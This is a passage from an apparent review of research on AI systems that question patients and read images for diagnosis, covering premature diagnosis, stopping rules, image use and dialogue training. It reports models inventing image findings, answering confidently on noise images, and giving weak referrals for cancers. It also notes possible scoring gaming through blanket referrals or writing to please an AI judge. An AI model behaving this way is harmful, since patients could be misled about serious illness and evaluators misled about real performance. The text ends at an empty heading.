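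| What GPT-4 received | Accuracy with four options | Accuracy without options |
|---|---|---|
| The written case | 82.0% | 48.6% |
| A conversation with the simulated patient | 62.7% | 26.4% |
| Only the patient's opening description | 52.0% | 13.3% |
| A one-paragraph summary of the conversation | 66.9% | 27.2% |

GPT-4 scored 19.3 points lower with answer options, and 22.2 points lower without them, when the written case was turned into a conversation. Asking questions improved its score over the patient's opening words alone, but only by a little over a third as much as having the full case did.

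Stopping too soon was only one cause of the fall in accuracy. Summarizing the conversation raised accuracy by 4.2 points on questions with answer options. The summary contained no new facts, so GPT-4 had evidently collected some information that it failed to put together.

CRAFT-MD instructed the model to ask about symptoms, medical history, medicines and family history until it was confident, but did not mention test results. MINT, which takes its MedQA cases from the CRAFT-MD collection, found laboratory results in 249 of 600. A model in CRAFT-MD could therefore have asked about every listed topic and still lacked a decisive blood test result.

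### Measuring how much the model asked

To detect premature commitment in a free conversation, an evaluator needs to know what the model asked before it committed. *MTDiag* (Chouayfati, Fichtl and colleagues, August 2026) presents a dataset built for this purpose from 1.3 million synthetic cases, about 68,000 real emergency department visits and 415 cases from published reports. Each symptom has a standard medical code, so a program can match a model's questions to the symptoms of a disease.

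In the example used to illustrate MTDiag, a patient has had a headache for three weeks. The cause is giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can lead to permanent blindness without treatment. In one dialogue, the examiner asks about a tender scalp, pain when chewing and changes in vision, and makes the right diagnosis. In the other, it asks about stress, screen time, hydration and family history, and settles on a tension headache. An accuracy score would record only that the second diagnosis was wrong. MTDiag would also show that the examiner only pursued its first idea and asked no question that could have revealed the dangerous disease.

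The dataset includes a score for premature diagnosis. Each symptom of the disease has a weight, from 1.0 if it is always present to 0.1 if it is very rare. A diagnosis counts as premature if the model makes it before the symptoms it has asked about reach a minimum total weight. Even a correct diagnosis can count as premature, which catches lucky guesses. But the weights reflect how common a symptom is in the disease, and a common symptom may do little to distinguish that disease from others. For example, asking whether the patient's head hurts does little to distinguish the two kinds of headache, because nearly everyone with either kind will say yes.

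Chouayfati and colleagues publish the MTDiag dataset and scoring method but leave the testing of models to future work, so there are no findings on current models yet. The two headache dialogues are illustrations and don't show how often any model makes this mistake. The team acknowledges that medicine has no established threshold for how much evidence is enough and lets the evaluator set one, so any premature-commitment rate measured with MTDiag will depend on that choice.

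### Weak lists early, strong diagnoses late

In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (*JAMA Network Open*, April 2026), Rao, Esmail and colleagues tested 21 models, from Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, on 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each case unfolds in steps, with questions about the differential diagnosis, then tests, the final diagnosis and treatment. The team ran every case three times and left optional reasoning settings off.

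The failure rate was highest for the differential diagnosis, often above 80%, and lowest for the final diagnosis. The hospital system Mass General Brigham, whose researchers led the study, announced that all the models reached a correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when given all the relevant information.

The scoring was very strict, so an 80% failure rate does not mean that the models' lists were mostly wrong. The questions ask the model to select every option that applies, and a response fails if it omits one correct option or includes one incorrect option. If a question has six options and a model judges each one correctly 75% of the time, independently of the others, it will get all six right only about 18% of the time (0.75⁶ ≈ 0.18) and fail 82% of the time. The actual results were similar, according to an article on the medical website Peter Attia MD, which puts accuracy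 on the differential at around 75% when partly correct answers earn partial credit.

Strict scoring probably also exaggerates the contrast between the two stages, because a final diagnosis tends to have fewer correct options to find. But some of the contrast is real. In the team's statistical model of accuracy, final-diagnosis questions scored about 21 points higher than differential questions.

The study by Rao and colleagues shows that these models' early lists of possible diseases were often incomplete or contained errors, at the stage when a clinician would use the list to decide what to ask next. In the headache example, a list without giant cell arteritis gives a system no reason to ask about vision. Rao and colleagues also conclude that the models "collapse prematurely onto single answers", but their failure rate can't establish that, because a model also fails if it lists too many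 diseases. The models also didn't choose when to stop, as the case material set the order and timing of the questions.

### Rules for stopping

The simplest way to prevent premature commitment is to tell the model to wait when it is unsure, which MINT's instructions did with mixed success. *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) tested five frontier models and found that safety-oriented prompts reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Without such prompts, the models chose an answer to 55–81% of MedQA questions with the correct option removed. Those questions mostly test whether a model will reject a faulty question, since waiting would not have supplied a right answer. On 861 HealthBench questions, which are closer to ordinary use, the models answered inappropriately an average of 30% of the time, when asking, abstaining, escalating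 or refusing would have been safer.

**Stated confidence.** Builders can have the model report how confident it is and stop once that reaches a threshold. The baseline version of *MeDxAgent* (2026) ends the consultation when its diagnosis agent reports at least 95% confidence. The model generates this number as text, so it may not be right 95% of the time when it reports 95% confidence. The rule can also fail even when the number is accurate.

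Suppose an invented patient with chest discomfort has an 80% probability of acid reflux, a 5% probability of acute coronary syndrome (a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart), and a 15% probability of some other cause. The system asks whether the discomfort burns after meals. In this example, 90% of people with reflux would say "yes", as would 45% of those with the heart condition and 5% of the rest. After a "yes", the probability of reflux rises to 96%, and that of the heart condition falls only to 3%. A system that stops asking questions when one diagnosis reaches 95% would now diagnose reflux. Yet the 3% risk is above the referral threshold of about 2% in the earlier example, so the patient should see a doctor.

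*Beyond Uncertainty Reduction* (2026) uses the same pair of diseases to make this point. It proposes planning questions with a loss that penalizes both a wrong leading diagnosis and any omission from the differential, with more weight on severe diseases. On two benchmarks, this approach was more accurate and needed fewer questions than methods designed only to reduce uncertainty. The result supports considering disease severity when deciding whether to stop asking questions, although simulated cases can't show whether the severity weights are right for real patients.

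**A separate decision step.** A separate part of the system can decide when to stop asking questions, as in multimodal AMIE. *CaRT* (2025) offers the most direct evidence for this approach. It trained one model to decide when to stop and used another, a small Qwen model, only to ask questions. The first model read each conversation one question and answer at a time until it decided to stop. On diagnosis, it outperformed other stopping methods, including asking a fixed number of questions. It also did better on skin cases unlike those in its training.

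In *MoBayes* (2026), the language model talks to the patient but has no access to the diagnostic probabilities. A separate statistical module updates them and stops the questioning at a threshold that the healthcare provider sets. A high threshold gives very few errors among the cases the system diagnoses but leaves more cases undiagnosed. Because the provider sets the threshold, this trade-off is explicit, which is an advantage over a model with a hidden stopping criterion.

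Even with a separate step for deciding whether there is enough information, a system can ask for too much or too little if the record is wrong, as in AMIE's thyroid case. The step also can't rule out a disease that isn't among the candidate diagnoses. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) starts with a set of equally likely diagnoses and removes those that don't fit the patient's answers. The system gives a diagnosis when its probability exceeds 95%, which in this setup happens only when a single candidate remains. If the true disease was missing from the initial set, the system can become certain of a wrong one by elimination.

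A limit on turns prevents endless questioning and keeps tests affordable to run. In *Active Evidence-Seeking and Diagnostic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), the model may end the conversation when it judges the evidence sufficient, but it must give a final diagnosis after ten turns. This makes some diagnoses premature, because a model that still has a good question to ask at turn ten has to guess. *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2026) adds pressure by prompting the model to gather enough information "in as few turns as possible". Such limits suit a benchmark, where every case needs a score. Outside a benchmark, a system that reaches its limit can send the patient to a clinician without naming a disease.

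Builders can also require the model to cover a checklist of topics before it gives a diagnosis. This guards against forgetting a whole area, such as medicines, and anyone can check the transcript to see whether the model covered the list. CRAFT-MD combined a short checklist with the model's own confidence, and accuracy still fell sharply, but the study had no comparison without the checklist, so the checklist's effect is unknown. A model can also easily cover a general checklist badly, as GPT-4o-mini did in 3MDBench.

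A more specific checklist would require the model to ask about dangerous alternatives to the diagnosis it is about to give. Before diagnosing a tension headache, the model would have to ask about vision, chewing and the scalp. In a related check, MTDiag's scoring can reject a diagnosis if the model never asked about a symptom that the disease requires. That check alone wouldn't protect the patient in the example, since a model could ask about every feature of a tension headache and still miss giant cell arteritis.

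None of these studies compares all four rules on the same model, so the evidence doesn't show which is best. CaRT gives some reason to prefer a trained stopping step to a fixed number of questions. Combining the rules can also offset their individual weaknesses. A builder could require the questions about dangerous alternatives, then let a separate step decide whether to continue, and hand the patient to a clinician if the conversation reaches the turn limit. A red flag should override all of these rules.

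## Using images within the conversation

A patient may not mention a red flag that shows only in a photograph. Even with the photograph, a system can fail in four ways. The table below illustrates them with a hypothetical patient who sends a picture of a dark, uneven mole and writes that it's probably just a freckle.

| Failure | What the system does | How a tester can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading a finding | Describes the uneven border as smooth | Compare the description with an expert's |
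| Inventing a finding | Reports bleeding that the photograph doesn't show | Compare with an expert's description, and include normal images |
| Ignoring the image | Agrees that it's a freckle because the patient wrote so | Remove or swap the photograph and see whether the answer changes |
| Giving unsafe guidance | Describes the mole correctly, then suggests waiting a month | Score the advice separately from the description |

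A diagnostic accuracy score cannot distinguish between these failures and can miss some of them completely. For example, a model that ignores the photograph and accepts what the patient says will still give the correct answer whenever the patient is right.

### Misread and invented findings

*Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (Yang, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of misread and invented findings. Its benchmark, ClinMM-Bench, presents 1,089 published case reports, with 3,760 images in total, over about five turns each. One patient had Chilaiditi syndrome, in which a loop of bowel lies between the liver and the diaphragm. A model mistook the gas in the bowel for gas in the gallbladder and diagnosed emphysematous cholecystitis, a dangerous infection. Another patient had a bleeding cavernoma, a cluster of abnormal blood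 vessels in the brain. The model reported cysts and the head of a tapeworm larva, neither of which was on the scan, and diagnosed a parasitic infection.

The team tested 15 models, and two AI judges compared each diagnosis with the published one. GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting had the highest rate of completely correct diagnoses, at 33.9% of cases, followed by Claude 4.5 Sonnet at 28.7%. The rate for the medically tuned MedGemma-27B was 6.6%. Journals tend to publish unusual cases, so Yang and colleagues warn against using these figures to estimate performance on common illnesses. They illustrate each type of error with a single case, so the examples don't show how often each type occurs.

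ClinMM-Bench measures hallucination as the share of statements in a model's reasoning that the reference reasoning doesn't support. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest rate, at 8.5%. The measure covers statements about symptoms and laboratory results as well as images, and it can count a true observation as a hallucination if the published report left it out. It is therefore only a rough guide to how often models report findings that aren't in the images.

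Images were still a weak point for newer models in June 2026. *MedBench v5* (2026) reports that leading models scored similarly on text-based clinical reasoning, but the best averaged only about 50 points on tasks with images. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were among the strongest on the image tasks, which included reading text in pictures and comparing scans taken at different times.

For multimodal AMIE, Saab and colleagues first tested whether the base model could read the kinds of images patients would send. Gemini 2.0 Flash matched or beat the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro on skin photographs, ECGs and clinical documents. The team judged Flash robust on skin photographs and documents but only good enough for a baseline on ECGs. The ECG task was hard because the model worked from a picture of the tracing instead of the raw signal and had to name possible diagnoses without a list to choose from.

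These perception tests only partly isolate perception. In the skin test and one of the two ECG tests, the model also received information about the patient, such as age and symptoms, so it could have reached some correct answers without the image. Running the same cases without the image would have shown how many.

In the consultations with actors, Saab and colleagues also had specialists rate the quality of each image and mark any findings that AMIE had reported but the image didn't show. AMIE's top-3 diagnostic accuracy was lower when the image was poor and when AMIE had reported a finding that wasn't there. Both drops were smaller than the doctors' in the same study.

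Saab and colleagues suggest that AMIE's structured reasoning may help it recover from a misinterpretation. But an invented finding would also have little effect on the diagnosis if AMIE relied mostly on the patient's words. As evidence against this explanation, the team reports that AMIE was more accurate when specialists thought it had used the image appropriately. That comparison is suggestive, but AMIE may simply have been better at both using the image and diagnosing the patient in easier cases.

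### Answers that do not depend on the image

Researchers can test more directly whether a model uses an image by removing it. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) did this with questions its team had selected as requiring both text and image. With the image, GPT-5 answered 66.3% correctly and Gemini 2.5 Pro 67.4%. Without it, most models still scored well above the 20% expected from guessing. The exception was GPT-4o, which scored 3.4%, mainly because it often refused to answer.

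In an exam, a model may score above chance without the image because the wording rules out some of the options, so such a score isn't necessarily a problem. In a consultation, however, a model that can answer confidently without a photograph may be less likely to ask for one, and the patient can't tell whether the answer was based on the photograph.

Giving the model the wrong image is a harsher test. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) describes replacing a patient's chest X-ray with one from another patient for whom the correct answer was the opposite. Even the models that did use images kept about half of their previously correct answers, which were now wrong. When the researchers covered the region that a radiologist had marked as the evidence, at most about a third of the correct answers changed.

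In the same study, these models were given random noise or an ordinary photograph in place of the X-ray and asked whether a particular finding was present, and they answered "no" every time. A patient who uploads the wrong file could therefore receive what sounds like a clear result. This is the same mistake as treating a missing photograph as a reassuring one, but it is harder to notice because the system appears to have examined something.

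Patients may also upload a scan with its written report. *ModaLens* (2026) tested how much the image matters when the model can read the report instead. One experiment asked a single question about each of 3,199 cases, and the correct answer was "yes" in 84.6% of them. The last column of the table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on "yes" cases and on "no" cases, which is 50% for a model that always gives the same answer.

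| What the model received | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Report, image and question | 93.1% | 90.8% |
| Report and question | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Image and question | 77.3% | 47.9% |
| Question only | 84.6% | 50.0% |

With the image and no report, the model did no better than chance on balanced accuracy, so the first row alone could give the false impression that it was good at reading scans. In a related experiment, swapping the image changed the answer less often overall when the report was present, although two findings showed the opposite. Relying on a radiologist's report is often sensible, but the report may be old or belong to another patient, and a model that barely uses the image is unlikely to detect this.

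### Sound descriptions and unsafe advice

*IMCBench* (Xenochristou, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) scored models' descriptions and advice separately, using 155 simulated skin consultations for each of eight models. Each consultation uses a real photograph of a lesion with a biopsy-confirmed diagnosis, and a synthetic health record chosen to fit it. The photographs cover 53 conditions, and 65 of the 155 lesions are malignant. Claude Haiku 4.5 plays the patient, who may be anxious, distrustful or vague. The patient sends the photograph within the first three messages, so the tested model doesn't have to ask for it. The tested model also sees the health record and is instructed not to give a definitive diagnosis.

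Two AI judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, scored each conversation from 1 to 5 on safety, accuracy and uncertainty handling. The safety score depends mainly on whether the patient receives a firm referral when the condition needs one. The accuracy score depends more on how well the model describes the lesion than on which conditions it suggests. The uncertainty score reflects whether the model's confidence fits the evidence. The team calibrated the judges' safety and accuracy scores against those of two clinicians on 35 conversations, though both judges were also among the models tested.

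| Model | Safety | Accuracy | Uncertainty | Overall | Conversations with safety of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.86 | 3.40 | 3.57 | 3.61 | 63.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.75 | 2.65 | 3.48 | 3.30 | 60.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.05 | 3.23 | 3.60 | 3.29 | 30.3% |
| Nova 2 Lite Think | 3.46 | 3.03 | 3.12 | 3.20 | 48.4% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 3.00 | 3.14 | 3.23 | 3.12 | 26.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.19 | 2.69 | 3.28 | 3.05 | 34.8% |
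| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.42 | 2.55 | 3.06 | 3.01 | 40.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 3.45 | 2.49 | 3.04 | 2.99 | 41.9% |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best overall score, 3.61, but more than a third of its conversations scored below 4 for safety. GPT-5.2 ranked second for accuracy but second to last for safety, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked second for safety but was among the weakest for accuracy. Across all conversations, accuracy and safety scores had a correlation of only 0.23, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

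Safety scores were 0.27 points lower for malignant lesions than for benign ones (3.24 against 3.51), and for rare conditions than for common ones (3.25 against 3.52). Accuracy stayed about the same in both comparisons, so worse descriptions can't explain the lower safety scores.

Xenochristou and colleagues trace the loss to models offering a harmless explanation followed by a conditional referral, such as seeing a doctor "if it doesn't improve in 7–14 days". A patient with a slow-growing cancer that looks no worse after two weeks may then decide not to seek care. Very low safety scores, of 2 or less, were about equally common for malignant and benign lesions (14.0% and 13.5%), but only 28.7% of the malignant conversations scored 4 or more, against 53.8% of the benign ones. Most of the shortfall therefore came from advice that was too weak rather than plainly dangerous.

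The scoring could produce this gap even if a model gave everyone the same advice. Waiting two weeks is reasonable for a wart and unsafe for a cancer, so the same advice gets different scores. The result therefore suggests that models' advice changes too little when the lesion is dangerous, but it doesn't show that models are more careless with cancers. The rubric also doesn't penalize needless referrals unless they are alarmist, so a model could raise its safety score by firmly referring everyone.

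IMCBench doesn't show where the advice goes wrong. A model may describe an irregular lesion well but fail to identify cancer as a possibility, which is a mistake in diagnosis. Or it may identify possible cancer and still recommend waiting, which is a mistake in judging what to do about a risk. The accuracy score can't separate these mistakes, because a good description with the wrong list of conditions can score higher than a poor description with the right condition. The descriptions themselves averaged only 2.90 out of 5.

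The team then removed the photograph or the health record and repeated the test with four models on 150 scenarios. Without the photograph, safety fell by 0.18 on average. Claude Opus 4.6 lost the most, 0.29, while the losses for GPT-5.2 and Nova 2 Lite Think were too small to distinguish from chance. The average probably understates the value of a photograph, because the simulated patient could still describe the lesion using details from a medical caption, which few real patients would have. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had put those details into everyday language.

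Without the health record, safety fell by 0.23. In that setup, the simulated patient revealed medical history only when asked, so some of the drop may be due to questions the models didn't ask. When people use a chatbot at home, it usually starts without a record too.

### Blurred photographs and vague patients

In a further experiment with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, Xenochristou and colleagues varied the quality of the photograph and how clearly and accurately the patient described the problem.

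| Patient's description | Photograph | Safety | Accuracy | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and accurate | Good | 3.23 | 3.29 | 3.49 |
| Clear and accurate | Degraded | 3.26 | 2.63 | 3.80 |
| Vague and inaccurate | Good | 3.23 | 2.58 | 3.81 |
| Vague and inaccurate | Degraded | 3.22 | 2.58 | 3.80 |

A degraded photograph lowered accuracy, and a vague, inaccurate patient lowered it just as much when the photograph was good. The second result is surprising because the accuracy score mainly measures how well the model describes the picture, and a model that looked carefully should have been able to correct a patient who got the colour or size wrong. Xenochristou and colleagues conclude that a good description needs both a usable image and a clear patient. Another possible explanation is that the models took part of their description from the patient's words, which would be a mild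 form of ignoring the image.

Safety hardly changed in any of the four conditions. The models may have remained suitably cautious when they couldn't see well, or they may have given much the same advice whatever the photograph showed. The second explanation would fit the weak response to malignant lesions.

### Skin tone, photographed screens and normal images

Redness can be harder to see on dark skin, so a model that reads photographs of light skin well may do worse on photographs of dark skin. IMCBench draws on 285 photographs, 39.3% of which show the two darkest of the six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale. Xenochristou and colleagues do not break down the IMCBench scores by skin type, although doing so would require no new conversations. Saab and colleagues found that AMIE's performance stayed stable when an AI model varied the demographics in the patient scenarios. But changing a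 written description doesn't test how well AMIE reads photographs of darker skin, and the team calls for more research on equity.

People often photograph a test result on a computer screen instead of sending the file. Glare or a slanted angle can hide a number in a laboratory report or distort the small distances that matter in an ECG. Saab and colleagues used phone photographs of a screen for half of their ECG and document scenarios. This made the study more realistic, but the accuracy results for poor images depend on the specialists' ratings and include skin photographs, so they don't show how much a photographed screen lowers accuracy compared with the original file.

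*MedRealMM* (2026) uses pictures that patients uploaded to a Chinese internet hospital. Its developers selected 5,620 difficult moments from real consultations in 64 departments, and models had to write the next reply. They tested 19 models and report that the images were critical to reliable performance. Even the leading models' replies were worse than those of the online doctors. Because the model joins each conversation after the images have arrived, the benchmark mainly tests how well models use pictures rather than how well they obtain them.

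Normal images are important for measuring how often a model reports findings that aren't there. Suppose 1,000 people each send a picture, and 20 of the pictures show a certain disease. A model that detects 18 of them but also reports the disease in 5% of the other 980 will raise 49 false alarms, so about 73% of its alarms will be wrong. A test set in which every picture shows the disease would reveal only the 90% detection rate. IMCBench includes benign lesions but no healthy skin, and every case in ClinMM-Bench ends in a diagnosis. Saab and colleagues included normal cases among AMIE's scenarios but combined their results with the rest.

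Even a correct reading of a normal image can lead to unsafe guidance. An ECG may look normal early in a heart attack, so telling a patient with crushing chest pain not to worry is unsafe even if the system has read the ECG correctly.

### Describing, asking again and declining

Developers can require a model to describe an image before it gives a diagnosis, as multimodal AMIE does. The description lets the patient object if the spots aren't blistered or the model is looking at the wrong part of the picture, though few patients could check a description of an ECG. Patient actors in the AMIE study rated its explanations of image findings higher than the doctors'. Saab and colleagues suggest that explicit descriptions may also have reassured the actors that the picture had arrived.

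There is less evidence that describing the image first makes the diagnosis more accurate. The ablation of AMIE's scaffold can't isolate the effect of the descriptions. In ClinMM-Bench, the rate of unsupported statements was slightly higher, by 1.8 to 3.4 percentage points, for Qwen3-VL models that reasoned at length before answering than for versions that didn't. Extended reasoning differs from a short image description, so this result only suggests that writing more doesn't guarantee closer attention to the image. IMCBench gives a stronger reason not to rely on descriptions alone, because descriptions of malignant lesions were no worse than those of other lesions, but the advice was still less safe.

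Some evidence supports asking for a better picture when the first is poor. In IMCBench, accuracy was 3.29 with good photographs and 2.63 with degraded ones when the patient described the problem well. Photograph quality made no difference to accuracy when the patient was vague, and it made no difference to safety in either case. A clearer picture is therefore most likely to help if the system also checks the patient's account against it and changes its advice when the two disagree. The experiment compared sets of good and degraded photographs, but it didn't test whether models ask for a better one or whether patients can supply it.

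The remaining safeguard is to decline to interpret an image that is missing, unreadable or of the wrong kind. GPT-4o's refusals in *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* show that a general-purpose model can do this, but every refusal counted as a wrong answer, so a benchmark may penalize the safeguard. Without it, a model may answer anyway, as the chest X-ray models did when they answered "no" to random noise. IMCBench's models expressed more suitable uncertainty when photographs were degraded, but they did so to the same extent when the photograph was good and the patient was vague. Xenochristou and colleagues acknowledge that this hedging may be formulaic.

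To test whether a model declines to interpret images for the right reasons, a developer would need to count refusals on both readable and unreadable images. A model that refuses everything would never misread a photograph, but it would be no use to a patient whose photograph shows a clear red flag. When a model declines, its reply has to make clear that it has not ruled anything out, so that the patient doesn't mistake the lack of a finding for a normal result.

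## What training on medical dialogues adds

The case for fine-tuning on medical dialogues starts from the claim that general-purpose models have learned to give users the answer they want, even when they should ask for a better photograph or decline to read a bad one. Developers train these models by rewarding replies that people rate as helpful, and a full answer usually looks more helpful than a question. But a clinician often does better by asking first. On this argument, a general model will keep answering too soon until someone trains it on consultations.

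The evidence for the claim about rewards is indirect, because it comes from how models behave. In *ATPO*, Cao, Bai and colleagues (2026) gave small general models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family exam cases with most of the facts removed. Qwen3-4B chose the right option in 44.9% of MedQA cases when it had to answer at once, but in only 40.1% when a prompt let it question a simulated patient first. Qwen3-8B's accuracy barely changed, rising from 45.2% to 46.0%. These results fit the claim, but small models may simply be bad at using the answers they get, whatever their training rewarded.

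It is also unclear how much asking better questions contributed to the best-known success of dialogue training. Tu and colleagues had the original AMIE write differential diagnoses from the doctors' conversations as well as from its own. Its lists were about equally accurate in both cases, and more accurate than the doctors' lists. AMIE was therefore about as good as the doctors at getting answers from patients, and its advantage came from interpreting them. The experiment doesn't show how well AMIE's base model would have questioned patients without the training.

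The claim that a model needs training on medical dialogues to ask good questions looks weaker now than ever. In KlinikeBench's results from September 2026, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, both sold for general use, raised almost 90% of the topics that clinicians considered essential. Their providers may have included medical conversations in the training data, but a clinic wouldn't have to add any.

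### Producing consultations to learn from

Dialogue training needs a large supply of consultations, and recordings of real ones turn out to be awkward material. Tu and colleagues had 98,919 transcripts of in-person visits in the United States. The transcripts missed many diseases and were full of slang, interruptions and half-finished sentences. They also averaged about 150 turns, far more than a text chat. The team used them anyway, but added simulated consultations to train AMIE from PaLM 2, Google's general language model at the time. In the method, which dates from January 2024, AMIE played every part:

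1. AMIE wrote a patient case for a given disease, using web passages about typical patients, symptoms and treatments.
2. One copy of AMIE played the patient and another the doctor, while a third decided when the conversation was over.
3. A fourth copy, the critic, knew the correct diagnosis and told the doctor how to improve.
4. The doctor started again with the same patient, with the earlier conversation still in view. The system went through this cycle of criticism and retrying twice.
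5. The team filtered out conversations that missed the diagnosis and trained AMIE on the rest, together with the real transcripts, exam questions and summaries of medical notes. The new version then went back to step 1.

Each round produced 11,686 conversations about 5,230 conditions. Google Research's web page *AMIE* calls this a "virtuous continuous learning cycle". Tu and colleagues are more cautious, noting that the gains depended on how well they could describe good dialogue to the critic. The final conversations may also be misleading examples, because by then the simulated doctor already had the patient's answers and advice from a critic with access to the diagnosis. Some of its well-aimed questions may have come from that information, and a model trained on them could start pursuing one disease before the patient has given it a reason to.

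In *PulseMind*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead used 98,000 real consultations, with 601,500 images that included scans, prescriptions and laboratory reports. Language models expanded the doctors' replies and physicians then corrected them, so the training text isn't exactly what the doctors wrote. The team started from Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a general model that accepts images. When trained only on public medical datasets, it won an average of 26.4% of comparisons with six other models on the team's consultation benchmark. Adding the consultations raised this to 65.2%. This is good evidence that training on consultations adds something that other medical data doesn't, at least on this benchmark.

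In *MedAction*, Hsu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built practice cases from 2,896 published case reports. The model receives the complaint, history and examination at the start and must then order tests. A simulator returns the result if the report contains it and otherwise replies that the test is unavailable. Two stronger models worked through these cases, at each turn ranking the possible diagnoses, naming the main remaining doubt and choosing tests to settle it. The team then cut off the end of an attempt if its leading diagnosis was further from the correct one than the first guess had been, measuring distance on a map of related diseases. They also removed turns whose tests had little to do with the changes in diagnosis that followed.

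MedAction gives a model the complete patient history and trains it to investigate the case, not to talk with the patient. It also tested training on tidy reconstructions of the case reports, in which every test was available and informative. The resulting model did no better than the untrained model with prompting. It learned the format of a diagnostic workup but got stuck when a case departed from the ideal path. This finding probably applies to conversations too, since a model seems to need practice with missing answers to cope with them.

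### Rewarding the right question

Training a model to imitate good consultations has limits, even when a stronger model generates them. Cao and colleagues first trained Qwen3-8B on 1,269 conversations generated by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which raised its MedQA accuracy from 46.0% to 53.8%. Training on conversations generated from 14,256 cases brought no further improvement. The team therefore turned to reinforcement learning, in which the model tries different behaviours and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

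ATPO gives the model 3 points for a correct final answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for an invalid format. Because this reward comes only at the end, after up to seven questions, it doesn't show which questions helped. ATPO therefore lets conversations branch. At a given turn, the model drafts four possible replies, and the simulated patient answers each question. A second model, called the critic, then estimates the value of each resulting conversation, meaning the reward it will eventually earn. If the format is valid, that value is 3 times the probability of a correct answer.

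Suppose that the critic puts the value at 1.5 before the next question, which means an even chance of success. If the four candidate questions lead to values of 2.4, 2.4, 0.6 and 0.6, the average is still 1.5, but the variance is 0.81. The choice of question matters a great deal here. If all four lead to 1.5, the variance is zero and any of them will do. ATPO combines two signals, after rescaling:

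- the gap between the critic's estimate before the question and the average of its estimates afterwards, with a weight of 0.3;
- the variance among the four candidates, with a weight of 0.7.

When the combined score is high, the program explores all four branches. Otherwise it usually keeps one at random, which saves computing time for the turns where the choice matters. Training then favours replies that raise the critic's prediction of the final result. The critic is trained on the branches' actual outcomes. ATPO reached 64.1% on MedQA, compared with 57.9% for a standard method that gives every turn in a conversation the same credit.

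ATPO rewards only the final choice from a visible list of options. A model that picks the correct option gets the full 3 points even if it never asks about a red flag.

For PulseMind's broader reward, a judging model compares each reply with replies from five other models on each of four criteria: proactiveness, accuracy, usefulness and language quality. The reward is the share of these 20 comparisons that the reply wins. Training with this reward raised the average win rate from 65.2% to 76.0%. When Xu and colleagues instead used a standard method with absolute scores, the win rate was 54.7%, lower than without reinforcement learning.

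### How large the gains are

The table shows results for the models trained by Hsu and colleagues, Cao and colleagues, and Xu and colleagues. Tu and colleagues' main comparison was between AMIE and doctors, so it doesn't measure AMIE's gain over PaLM 2.

| Method and starting model | Test | Against the starting model | Against general models without the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedAction, II-Medical-8B | MedR-Bench: order tests, then diagnose | 51% → 74% correct | GPT-5.4: 81% |
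| ATPO, Qwen3-8B | MedQA cases with a simulated patient | 46.0% → 64.1% correct | GPT-4o: 63.2%; Gemini 2.5 Pro: 68.7% |
| PulseMind, Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Its own benchmark, with images | Wins 86% of comparisons | Wins 94% against GPT-4o, 54% against Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| PulseMind, Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Its own benchmark, text only | Wins 54% of comparisons | Wins 73% against GPT-4o, 72% against Gemini 2.5 Pro |

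MedAction's gain is large, and the evidence for it comes from a clinician as well as an AI judge. The clinician, who didn't know which model was which, reviewed 100 difficult cases and found that redundant tests fell from 49.1% to 18.4%. The share of tests rated safe hardly changed (89.6% before training and 89.0% after). However, II-Medical-8B already had medical training, so the gain shows what practice in ordering tests adds to it.

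ATPO's lead over GPT-4o is less than one percentage point, about as much as scores vary between repeated runs, and GPT-4o was already an old model in March 2026. The 18-point gain over Qwen3-8B is much more convincing.

PulseMind's win rates are the hardest to interpret. GPT-4 judged the benchmark on the same four criteria that the training rewarded, so some of the gain may come from learning to write what GPT-4 rates highly. Win rates also don't measure how much better the replies were. On a five-point scale, PulseMind averaged 4.35, Gemini 2.5 Pro 4.31 and the untrained Qwen model 4.23. For proactiveness, which includes asking about missing information, PulseMind scored 3.92 and Gemini 3.91. Medical experts agreed with GPT-4's comparisons far more often than with its absolute scores, so the wins are probably real, but many may be small.

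### General models without the training

The last column of the table is also the main evidence against dialogue training. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with only a prompt, beat the ATPO model on all three of Cao and colleagues' test sets. GPT-5.4 beat the MedAction model by 7 points on MedR-Bench and by 13 on a set of rare diseases. The leading laboratories have since released newer models. A small tuned model may still be worth having for privacy and cost, because a hospital can run it on its own computers and keep patient data there. But these results give a buyer who only wants accuracy little reason to choose it.

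Starting with a model already specialized in medicine may not help much either. In a later extension, Hsu and colleagues trained several models by imitation and then reinforcement learning. The general-purpose Qwen3.5-27B rose from 46% to 77%, while the medical model MedGemma-27B rose from 65% to 74%. Some of the initial gap may come from the setup, because MedGemma's starting score matches the one from an earlier experiment with different instructions, and the researchers warn against comparing results across the two experiments.

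Google tuned the 2024 version of AMIE on dialogues, but built the later multimodal version and the version used in the clinic as scaffolds around unchanged Gemini models. For disease management, it did give a Gemini-based model further training. Liévin and colleagues write that earlier versions might only have suggested an antibiotic, whereas the new version names the drug, dose and duration. But this version also looks up clinical guidelines and has a separate planning agent, so the added detail may not come from the training.

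### What tuning can damage

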